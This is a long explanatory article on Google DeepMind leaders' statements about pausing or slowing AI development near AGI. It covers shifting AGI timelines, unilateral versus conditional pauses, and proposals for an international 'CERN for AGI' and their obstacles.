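# Google DeepMind's leaders on slowing down near AGI if others would

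## Google DeepMind, AGI and what slowing down would mean

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It is one of the few frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models of their time (frontier models). Some of its leaders have said that AI development should slow down as it nears artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, and that they would favour a pause if rival companies and governments took part. The implications are unclear because the statements go back years and "slow down" covers several different things, some of which would barely affect how fast models improve. The important questions about each statement are what the speaker said, what job the speaker held at the time, and whether it obliges Google DeepMind to do anything now.

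### The company and the people who speak for it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. AGI was the aim from the beginning. In a conversation at Stanford, Hassabis recalled the pitch to investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). Google bought the company in 2014. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Speed was a stated purpose of the merger. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that building more general AI "safely and responsibly" meant working "with greater speed". The lab's scientific reputation rests on systems like AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its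 main commercial product is Gemini, a family of models behind a chatbot of the same name and many other Google services.

Hassabis led the merged lab as chief executive until August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. What he said before that date he said as the person running the lab. What he has said since, including his shortest forecast for AGI, comes from someone who has handed over the daily decisions. (Press reports blur this: some articles from October 2026 still call him chief executive.)

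Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab. In June 2025, while he was its chief technology officer, he also became Google's chief AI architect, a new post, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He still reported to Hassabis as chief technology officer. Since August 2026 he has been senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and overseeing Gemini development and frontier research.

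Legg is the lab's chief AGI scientist and an early promoter of the term "AGI". In September 2026 he also became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for writing about AGI's effects on society. He leads it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote one of the institute's first pieces, on whether people can still follow how AI models reason. Hassabis, Manyika and Legg wrote in their introductory essay that researchers there "will not always agree", so an article by Shah and Dragan is better evidence of opinion inside the lab than of company policy.

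### What Hassabis means by AGI

In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis defined AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". Today's models can be brilliant at one task and poor at the next. Because the definition requires all of the brain's cognitive capabilities, such a system does not qualify, however high its best scores.

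Hassabis also wants originality, and has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes it as training a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then seeing whether it can work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did by 1915. In a Chinese article, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), the knowledge stops at 1901 and the system has to reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers. Both versions require the system to come up with a new theory, which is much harder than answering questions somebody else has set.

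OpenAI defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive labour, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report on Legg. A system could meet this definition years before it meets Hassabis's, because most paid work does not require anything like the discovery of relativity. A model might do most office work and still fall far short of Hassabis's standard. People who use OpenAI's definition would therefore probably announce AGI first.

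### How near the speakers think it is

In 2025 Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, repeated that figure to him at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) has the transcript. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a machine can check the output. In the natural sciences, checking an answer may require an experiment, which takes time. He also thought models still could not do the hardest part of science, coming up with the question or hypothesis.

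The estimates he gave after that were shorter. In an April interview he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, and in June, at Stanford, he said three to five years, give or take one. Both figures are in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report that traces his forecasts through the year. In his July essay he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", and in his August message to staff about his change of job he called it "close at hand". In October he told Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal that he expected it in two to three years, saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) is one of several reports of that interview.

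His June 2026 estimate of three to five years runs from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and his October estimate of two to three years runs from late 2028 to late 2029. The far end of his range therefore moved about twenty months earlier in four months. The shift looks smaller compared with January, when he gave even odds of AGI by 2030, because the whole October range falls before then. His confidence has probably changed more, since he now talks as though he expects AGI before 2030. His own words make clear that his timeline has shortened, but the size of the change is uncertain because he attached no probability to the October range and the starting point is disputed. Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite longer windows from early 2026, and 程 has him saying five to ten years for a long time before that.

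Legg's forecast has changed less. In September 2026 he repeated an older forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI", the least capable system that would count as AGI, by 2028. This is a lower standard than Hassabis uses, so the two forecasts are compatible. Both put AGI only a few product generations away.

The recent record gives some reason not to dismiss these claims as salesmanship. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Professional-grade forecasters and the general public had expected too little. The heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to arrive in six to eighteen months. That is a decent record over a short period, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because forecasters do not agree on what they are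 forecasting.

### Who decides that AGI is near

A promise to slow down near AGI requires someone to judge when AGI is near, and in September 2026 industry leaders disagreed about whether it had already arrived. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president Greg Brockman declared that humanity had entered the age of AGI. Three days later a podcast host asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, how many years away AGI was, and Huang said he thought it was now. He added, according to 程, that there was zero chance of thousands of AI agents building another Nvidia. Legg disagreed with both men. He acknowledged that the new models did impressive things, but according to 凤凰网 he did not think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

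If every lab had pledged to slow down before AGI, Brockman's view would imply that the time to do so had already passed, while Legg's would imply that it was still ahead, perhaps by a couple of years. Both were judging the same model, and both work for companies with a stake in the answer. A company can benefit from announcing AGI when it launches a product, or from saying that AGI is still some way off when it wants to carry on training. Under a definition as demanding as Hassabis's, a company could easily keep saying in good faith, for a long time, that AGI had not arrived.

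Progress may also be gradual, with each new model looking like a modest step from the one before. There would then be no particular day on which AGI arrives or becomes near.

Hassabis already seems to consider AGI near. He called it "close at hand" in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the August announcement he published with Pichai. In the same announcement, Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". The call to accelerate does not strictly contradict an offer to slow down if rivals do the same, since that offer requires nothing while rivals press on. But it does suggest that believing AGI is close has not, by itself, led Google to slow down.

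Hassabis has also not settled who else might decide on a slowdown. In the July essay he proposed a US standards body that could coordinate one "if deemed necessary", but he did not say who would decide this or on what evidence. He is wary of leaving the decision to legislators for now. He told the Journal in October that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and that rules written before people understand the technology would almost certainly be wrong. A more usable trigger would probably avoid the word AGI and name something outsiders can test, such as a model's ability to carry out a research project without help.

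### What a lab would actually slow

A pause is a temporary halt to training or developing more capable models. A slowdown, or pacing, is a deliberate reduction in how fast models become more capable, short of a halt. People use both words loosely, so it helps to ask which activity they mean.

The mildest option is to delay releases. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival lab Anthropic, suggested in September 2026 that labs release frontier models more slowly without fully stopping research and development. Legg called this worth considering, though he thought the details needed serious discussion. Delays give everyone else more time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws that a new model could exploit. But a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a lab could delay every release by six months without slowing its training.

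A cap on training goes further. Labs would agree not to use more than a set amount of computing power to train any one model, or not to train models past some level of ability. Limits on computing power are practical because inspectors can count chips and data centres. But researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware, so a fixed cap restricts AI development less each year.

Halting research would close that gap by also stopping work on better methods. It is the hardest kind of halt to check, because a team can test an idea on a small scale, leaving little for outsiders to see. It could also do harm if it included safety research, some of which depends on studying the most capable models.

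The last option is to limit the use of AI to build AI, because of worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create their own, more capable successors. At Davos, Amodei described how a lab could make models that are good at coding and AI research and use them to produce the next generation faster, which would then speed up the one after. He said that some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code themselves. Chip manufacturing and training runs are harder to speed up, and Hassabis doubted on the same stage that the loop could close without people in every field. By July, though, he was listing "recursively self-improving systems" among the things that would need robust safeguards. A limit on using AI to build AI would remove only the acceleration and let human researchers carry on at their own pace. The line would be hard to draw, because the same tool may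 be able to help an engineer fix a bug and design the next model.

### Alone, or only with others

A unilateral pause is one that a company or country makes whatever others do. A conditional pause is one it says it would join if named others paused too. This difference matters a great deal when a lab's leaders say they would be willing to stop, because a company that promises to pause unilaterally may fall behind its competitors, while one that promises a conditional pause doesn't have to do anything until the others agree, which may never happen.

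A conditional promise can still be useful. If several labs each say they would stop provided the rest did, someone could try to turn those statements into an agreement. But to be worth much, the promise has to name the other parties and specify what they would have to stop doing. It also needs a way for each party to verify that the rest are keeping to the deal. Without these, the company that made the promise can always reply that its condition has not been met, and nobody can show otherwise.

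How easily Google DeepMind's condition for slowing down could be met depends on who counts as "the others". In his July essay, Hassabis described the race as both commercial and geopolitical. A handful of executives could meet the condition, competition law permitting, if it covers only two or three American competitors, but it would need a deal between governments if it covers every frontier lab in the United States and China.

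## Hassabis's early plan to pause close to AGI

In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, described a pause near AGI without mentioning any rival company or country. He was speaking to the mathematician Hannah Fry in *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022), the last episode in a season of Google DeepMind's podcast. The interview is good evidence of what he thought before the commercial race took hold. Accounts of earlier versions of the plan are mostly second-hand, and he made his later statements when competitors were close behind.

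### The 2022 interview

Fry asked whether DeepMind had "a responsibility to hit pause at any point", and Hassabis answered "Potentially". He had always imagined that as the technology approached a "gray zone" before AGI, the best thing "might be to pause the pushing of the performance of these systems". Researchers could then analyse the systems in minute detail, and "maybe even prove things mathematically" about them, to learn their limits. He thought all the world's greatest minds should probably be working on the problem by then. He had already pitched the idea to Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, arguing that this work mattered more than the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He called the gathering "Avengers assembled", after the superhero team, and said it was a bit of a dream of his.

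Hassabis hedged his answer with "potentially", "might", "maybe" and "probably", and it reads more like a hope than a company policy. It also concerned something fairly distant, since he expected AGI in "the next decade or two" and Legg, in an earlier episode, put even odds on roughly 2030.

The trigger for the pause was vague. Earlier in the interview, Hassabis had said that progress would probably be incremental until AI crossed some threshold, and that things would start to feel "interesting and strange" in a middle zone before then. He would be looking for a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that held up, or a system that came up with its own problem to solve. Read loosely, the first of these had already happened. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published in 2026, Hassabis said AlphaGo's new strategies in its 2016 match were the moment he had been waiting for, when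 an AI came up with something novel, though he added that there were higher levels of creativity. A stricter standard might be met too late. A new theory that holds up is close to what his Einstein Test requires of AGI itself, so a lab that waited for one could easily pass the point at which it meant to pause.

Hassabis wanted to stop the push for better performance. Researchers would keep studying the systems they already had, and presumably running them, so his plan most resembles a cap on training while safety research continues.

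He did not say how long the pause would last or who would end it. By implication, it would end once researchers understood the systems well enough to know their limits, which could take far longer if "understood" means "proved". Researchers can prove narrow facts about some neural networks, for example that tiny changes to a photograph will not change the label a network gives it. But there is no agreed mathematical definition of a property like "will not deceive the people who use it", so researchers have no exact statement to prove. Waiting for proofs of that kind might take decades, but the pause might be over in a month if it lasted only until the assembled scientists felt they had learned enough.

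The plan also does not fit well with a danger that worried Hassabis. When Fry asked what kept him awake at night, he said one of his biggest worries was what humans would do with AI on the way to AGI. Proving things about a system's limits would help if the system behaved in ways its builders did not expect, but it would do much less to stop a person from using a well-understood system to cause harm. A pause could give governments time to deal with misuse, and Hassabis did say that society was not yet ready for AGI, but he did not offer this as a reason for pausing.

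### Older versions of the idea

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby traces the plan further back in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind based partly on more than thirty hours of interviews with Hassabis. In a passage included in *Book review*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought a "singleton" offered the best shot at safe AI. The word here means a single project that builds the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with no serious competitor. Hassabis pictured "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center" working on nothing else. Mallaby likens this to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and to the space station in the novel *Ender's Game* where an army trains gifted children to fight aliens.

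Mallaby writes that the idea came up in conversation periodically. This is his own wording rather than a dated quotation from Hassabis, so it is weaker evidence than the podcast. Mallaby also told an anecdote at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. DeepMind's first office was near the London crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and in Mallaby's retelling Hassabis found this perfect, "because we are the new Manhattan Project". This is also weaker evidence than the podcast, since Mallaby was telling a story to a live audience and the wording is probably loose.

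These older accounts don't include a pause, because a team without competitors could go as slowly as it liked. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for this. It began as a race against Germany, but its scientists tested their first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had left once it was clear that there was no German bomb to beat, but nearly everyone else stayed. Gathering the best scientists in one place does not make them stop, and the 2022 version is better because Hassabis at least said there should be a stop.

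The single-team plan failed in 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at Musk's company SpaceX. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was angry because he believed they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to double-cross him.

OpenAI's founders argued that a profit-making company like Google should not control such a technology, and that AI should be open and shared with everybody. Their motives were mixed (Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and was still bitter about losing to Google), but the objection doesn't depend on their motives. A single careful team reassures only people who trust its owner, and DeepMind's own leaders spent years trying to get more independence from Google, which owned it.

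### Whether rivals had to pause too

In 2022, Fry asked Hassabis about DeepMind's own responsibility, and he did not say that DeepMind would pause only if rivals such as OpenAI did. He added that condition in later years. Taken literally, his 2022 answer means he was open to a unilateral pause. But he also imagined the world's greatest minds working on the problem together, which is hard to arrange while many of them work for labs that are still racing. His words are too tentative to count as a promise to stop alone, and any reading of what he had in mind would be a guess.

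If DeepMind had been two years ahead of everyone else, it could have paused alone for a year, spent that year on safety, and still reached AGI first. With a lead of three months, the same pause would have left the last steps to a competitor that might not pause at all. So the plan needed either a long lead or an agreement with competitors to pause, and in 2022 Hassabis did not mention an agreement.

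DeepMind's leaders seem to have believed they had the lead. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby said the company was "way ahead" when OpenAI started and was not really worried until ChatGPT. *Book review* argues that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws (the regular patterns by which models improve as developers add data and computing power) around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. If that is right, Hassabis was describing a front-runner's plan when his company may already have been behind in language models, which were about to become the most important part of the field. By 2026 Mallaby was calling the leading labs' models "super close", with the top spot changing hands within months, so the leading lab could pause only very briefly before losing its lead.

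### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". About five months later, around the time of the merger with Google Brain, Hassabis told him "This is wartime" and complained that OpenAI and its backer Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

On 30 May 2023, Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic also signed. The organisers kept the text short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to show how many experts shared that concern.

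That breadth meant the signatories asked for nothing specific. They did not call for a pause, a slowdown, a limit on training or a new law, and they did not commit to changing anything at their own companies. The head of a lab could sign the statement and still approve a larger training run without contradicting it. The statement still has some value for anyone who wants a coordinated pause, because the heads of three competing labs acknowledged the same danger, and none of them can now easily claim that the others don't take it seriously.

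In March the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published a more concrete proposal, an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Hassabis did not sign it. This is consistent with what he told Fry, because he had imagined a pause close to AGI and GPT-4 was well short of that. According to Mallaby, Hassabis suggested to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in 2023 that Britain host an AI safety conference and invite China. Sunak held it at Bletchley Park late that year. Mallaby concludes that it started a conversation but produced no concrete result.

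### What Hassabis says went wrong

By 2026 Hassabis was openly disappointed. In the Stanford conversation, while still chief executive, he said the technology had gone amazingly well but the environment around it was "not the ideal. Far from it." He said that if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility, perhaps one like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The best minds would have criticised each other's ideas and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. This approach is slower than the one he described in 2022, because the care would have run through the whole project instead of starting near the end. He thought it might have delayed AGI by ten years.

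Hassabis argues that people would not have had to wait ten years for the cures AGI might bring, because researchers could have split off parts of the general technology along the way and built specialised systems like AlphaFold. AlphaFold is a strong example, since about three million researchers use it, but it may be unusual. Its builders had a clear objective and around 150,000 known protein structures to train on, the product of some fifty years of laboratory work. Few scientific problems come with anything similar. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that there should be twenty AlphaFolds and that there aren't enough examples. There might be more if the industry had put less of its money and talent into chatbots, but there is no way to check.

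Hassabis said he had been very worried about a race ten to fifteen years earlier, but he was surprised by how well transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, handled language. He had not expected a system to learn so much from internet text without acting in the world. Once one could, companies had a product they could improve with engineering and money. The result was what he called probably "the most ferocious competitive environment" there had ever been, along with rivalry between the United States and China.

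Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. *Book review* questions this, pointing out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today have agreed on nuclear non-proliferation. It also says that Musk and Altman set off the race for reasons that had little to do with China.

Hassabis's own explanation was that the labs are in a prisoners' dilemma. All of them would be better off if everyone took care, but a lab that spends longer making a model safe loses ground to one that just releases it, so each has a reason to hurry whatever the others do. He told the Stanford audience that the labs urgently needed to change this and that "some form of government involvement" was part of the answer. But he worried that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a field where something new happens every week.

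## The proposal for a CERN for AGI, and Davos 2025

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he would rather have built AGI somewhere like CERN, an idea he had been proposing in public since at least October 2023. This "CERN for AGI" is his most concrete answer to how rivals could take care together. He uses the term to mean an international laboratory where scientists would jointly take the last steps to AGI. Other people use nearly the same name for quite different institutions, and one of the most detailed designs would add a competitor to the race.

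### From safety research to building AGI

A week before the Bletchley Park summit, Hassabis told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as the climate crisis. According to Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, he thought oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research for governments but runs no laboratories and can't give orders. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the interview, *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he also hoped for a CERN for AI safety and an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023) quotes him as saying that none of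 these comparisons was "directly applicable", though they offered "valuable lessons".

A laboratory for AI safety would not slow AI development by itself, because companies could keep training larger models while it did its research. In a 2024 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis described a larger project. He returned to his "Avengers assembled" idea and said he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the final few years of the AGI project. Countries would cooperate to build AGI using designs they had good reason to think were safe. After that stage, different people and countries could have their own AI systems.

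Hassabis's appearance at Davos in January 2025 adds very little. He appeared with Ardem Patapoutian, a neuroscientist at Scripps Research, in a session on AI and biology, which Digital Watch's *Folding Science* (2025) summarises. Ranger (2025), in *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief*, reports that Hassabis hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year and eventually to simulate a whole cell. Ranger mentions nothing about the pace of AI development or cooperation between labs. The most relevant remark is that systems like AlphaFold are "bespoke models" built on the same principles as general ones, which fits Hassabis's later argument that medicine need not wait for AGI.

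Three weeks later, in Paris during the AI Action Summit, he proposed three institutions. He was on stage with Amodei, the day after a combative speech by the American vice president, JD Vance. He hoped for a "CERN for AGI", an international research collaboration on the last few steps towards the first AGIs. He also wanted an equivalent of the IAEA to monitor both sensible projects and riskier ones. Finally, he said that some governing body was necessary, ideally something like the UN, though geopolitics made that look hardly possible. He didn't define this body's job, but since the other two would cover research and monitoring, it would presumably decide how the world uses the results.

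The moderator had prompted part of this by asking whether the two men worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Hassabis said he worried about such scenarios all the time, and that the people leading the technology probably had too much responsibility. So he was asking, at least in part, for institutions that would take some decisions away from people like him.

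In an interview from the same week, Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis said of the rules for AGI that "it has to be international," because otherwise nations would compete. Axios noted that he had no specific recipe for getting there. He pointed to climate as a sign of how hard it would be: "There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well."

Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, asked Hassabis in April 2025 what kept him up at night, as Fry had three years earlier. This time Hassabis named international standards and cooperation "as we get towards the final steps of AGI", and he wanted companies and researchers to cooperate as well as countries. Earlier in the interview, he had said that he did not expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough to matter, and that new technology would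 have to solve the problem. This is awkward because he had previously held up climate diplomacy as a place to start. New technology may solve the climate problem even if diplomacy fails, but an agreement to build AGI carefully is only useful if it comes before AGI.

His other remarks that spring were about the need for cooperation and the poor prospects for it. At a summit in April he said that regulation was "not really of much use" if it covered only a small part of the world, according to TIME (2025). On 2 June, at the South by Southwest festival in London, he said that anything meaningful would need "some sort of international cooperation or collaboration" and that this looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". The news agency report in The Star, *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*, doesn't mention CERN. Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO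 lists 2 AGI existential risks to society* cites an interview with WIRED in which he said that "today's AI systems" did not warrant a pause.

In January 2026 Hassabis told Bloomberg that scientific collaboration near AGI had always been his "dream", a remark that *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces. By June, in the conversation McDowell published, he was speaking of it as a missed chance. In July he proposed a standards body led by the United States, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported. He may still think a joint laboratory would be best, but he seems to have stopped expecting one.

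### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954 to rebuild European physics after the war, under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. About two dozen member states now fund the laboratory, roughly in proportion to their national income, and run it through a council. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, describes this arrangement in an analysis of whether AI could use something similar. Each state sends one delegate for its government and one for its scientists but has a single vote, and a simple majority settles most decisions. The treaty also gives CERN legal immunities, which give it more protection from political pressure than a national laboratory could have.

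In return, the members get machines that none of them could afford alone. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build the Large Hadron Collider over about a decade. Most of its users work for universities in their home countries, run their experiments on the shared machine and publish what they find. CERN's founding convention requires it to make its results generally available and to stay out of military work.

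The convention does not stop anyone from building accelerators elsewhere, and others have. Fermilab, an American laboratory near Chicago, competed with CERN to find the Higgs boson until 2011. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own joint institute at Dubna in 1956, two years after CERN began. CERN now has the world's most powerful collider partly because the US Congress cancelled a larger one in 1993 to save money. CERN has few rivals because hardly anyone else will pay for such a machine, whereas AI companies are spending heavily to compete with each other.

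### What AGI would change

A CERN for AGI would probably give up open publication first. Hassabis said in the 2024 podcast that openness is almost always good for science, but he made an exception for technologies that can do serious harm as well as good, including AGI. He called releasing an open model a "one-way door", since the developer can't recall it. If the project published everything, it would give AGI to everybody, including criminals and governments that had refused to join. Outsiders might reasonably suspect a weapons programme if it kept everything secret. It could publish safety findings and keep only the models secret, but a discovery about why a model fails is often also a hint about how to build a better one.

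Security would also be much harder. The Large Hadron Collider, which sits in a 27-kilometre tunnel, is too big to steal, but a thief could carry a copy of a trained model on a few storage drives, because the model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. CERN spreads knowledge through visiting scientists, who go home and tell their colleagues what they learned. An international AGI laboratory would depend on such visitors too, and its secrets would leak through them.

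The commercial value of AGI is another difficulty for the proposal. CERN doesn't sell its physics discoveries, and in 1993 it gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which its staff had invented. It's hard to imagine governments doing the same with a machine that could do most of the paid work in their economies. Members would have to agree beforehand who could use the system, who could sell access to it and what the countries outside would get.

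A joint project would also need enormous computing power. In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint called *Building CERN for AI*. It reported that the European Union capped its investment in each of its public "AI factories" at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, while companies like OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000. It proposed spending €30–35 billion over three years. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Chatham House points out that a computing centre can grow one rack of chips at a time, so it need not take as long to build as a collider. Even so, the fastest way to equip a joint laboratory would be to use companies' existing data centres, which would make the project dependent on those companies from the start.

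### Which designs would slow anything

Chatham House considers a laboratory that would study AI safety and might not build frontier models. It would need its own computers and access to the companies' best models and training data. It could develop tools that companies have little reason to fund, such as shared tests of model reliability and tools for auditing models. Several well-known people have supported some version of the idea, including the computer scientist Gary Marcus and Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Such a laboratory might slow development indirectly if its tests revealed a danger and a regulator acted on the results. Chatham House also raises the concern that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they are best placed to notice problems early.

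Only CFG's design would add a competitor. The institution's first members would be the countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The design borrows more from ARPA, the American defence research agency behind the forerunner of the internet, than from CERN. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, and in-house teams would do the sensitive work. CFG wants the institution to make Europe more competitive and secure "from day one", and to have the foundations to "one day responsibly push the envelope" on the world's most advanced systems.

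There is a decent safety argument for this. A public laboratory that put trustworthiness first might find methods that private labs could copy, and Europe might have more say over a technology it helped to build. But neither the United States nor China would be a founding member, and no existing lab would have to stop anything. European governments would also have spent tens of billions of euros on catching up, and would be very disappointed if their laboratory then announced that everyone ought to slow down.

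In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a far more drastic plan. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would impose a moratorium on everyone else. Work on narrower systems such as AlphaFold could continue. The main difficulty would be getting governments to agree to the moratorium, and the proposal leaves open how to do that.

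Nearly all of the slowdown in development would come from a ban like this, not from the laboratory. In principle, governments could adopt the ban without building the laboratory. But the laboratory might make the ban acceptable, because a country that gave up its own AGI programme would get a share in the joint one.

Hassabis's version lies somewhere between these designs, and in his Paris remarks he left open what would happen to frontier work outside the joint project. He probably did not mean to ban it, because the monitoring agency would need sensible and risky projects to watch over. If outside work continued, the joint laboratory would not slow the race unless nearly all the leading labs moved their most advanced work into it. If Google and Anthropic joined while OpenAI and the Chinese labs stayed out, for example, the scientists inside would have the same reason to hurry that Google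 has today.

A laboratory with Google's chips and several companies' best researchers could probably reach AGI sooner than any of those companies separately, if its member states wanted it to. The Manhattan Project took only about three years to produce a bomb. Hassabis assumes the member states would want the laboratory to be careful, but it would be patient only if they instructed it to be.

### Objections to a single project

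Some of the resistance comes from the worry that whoever controlled the only AGI project might end up with more power than any government has today. OpenAI's founders raised a version of this worry about Google in 2015. Chatham House sees some protection in CERN's rules, because giving each state one vote stops any single member from dominating. It mentions that CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. This is reassuring only up to a point, because CERN's members are mostly middle-sized European democracies that trust each other fairly well. The United States would be unlikely to accept the same vote as Bulgaria in a project that ran on American chips in American data centres, and if it lost an important vote, it could switch the machines off or take them over.

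A defender can answer that power over AI is already concentrated in a handful of companies with unelected boards, and that a council of governments would be an improvement. Hassabis would presumably repeat what he said on the 2024 podcast, that countries would get their own AI systems once the dangerous stage is over. This relies on the people in charge of the project handing over what they have built. They would have good excuses for delay, because they would also judge whether the dangerous stage was over.

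A single project is also a single point of failure. If its scientists shared a mistaken belief about safety, no rival team could catch it, and one theft could release the most capable model in the world. At CERN, two separate teams, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors on the same collider and analysed their data independently, and each found the Higgs boson in 2012. An AGI laboratory could likewise have two teams that checked each other's work without racing to sell it. That would help with errors but not much with theft. One site is easier to guard well than ten, but every spy agency outside the project would concentrate on it.

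Distrust between the great powers is the hardest problem. Chatham House thinks it is arguably harder to start an international body now than just after the Second World War, with most leading labs in two countries that are close to a new cold war. CERN avoided that kind of rivalry because neither superpower was a founder. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, but the plan failed. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. An AGI project would run into the same argument over who gives up model weights first, and copies of weights are much easier to hide than bombs.

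ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a more hopeful precedent. Its members include China, Russia, the United States and the European Union, which shows that rivals can build something expensive together. But Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the idea to Ronald Reagan in 1985, the members signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor still isn't running. Even CERN took eight years from the first proposal, in 1949, to its first working accelerator. Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, which would have left just enough time for a second CERN, but in October 2026 he estimated two to three years, which is too short.

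China may not be the main obstacle, either. The Star reports that it was among the 58 countries that called for closer coordination on AI governance at the Paris summit. Critics had already complained that the text contained no enforceable commitments, so China's support is weak evidence that it would open its laboratories to inspectors. But Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, and the United States, where its parent company is based, refused to sign even this text.

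Companies have their own reasons not to share their models. Testing a model properly may require a copy of it, and a copy can leak to competitors. Chatham House notes that the leading labs, including Google DeepMind, have promised to let selected researchers examine their models, but it questions how much voluntary promises are worth without legal requirements. It points to aerospace, where safety rules require manufacturers to share information. Some research on how models work may also be possible on older models, which companies would share more readily. Neither legal requirements of this kind nor access to older models would be enough for a joint laboratory that builds AGI, because it would need the newest models and the people who know how to train the next ones.

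### What Google would have to give up

Under CFG's plan, Google would give up nothing but would face a new competitor. A safety laboratory of the kind Chatham House describes would require Google to give up some secrecy and staff time. A joint project to build AGI would require much more. Google would have to contribute its best model weights, its training methods, a large share of its chips and many of its senior researchers. It would also have to stop training more capable models on its own, or it would be competing with the joint project. And it would have to share the first AGI's earnings.

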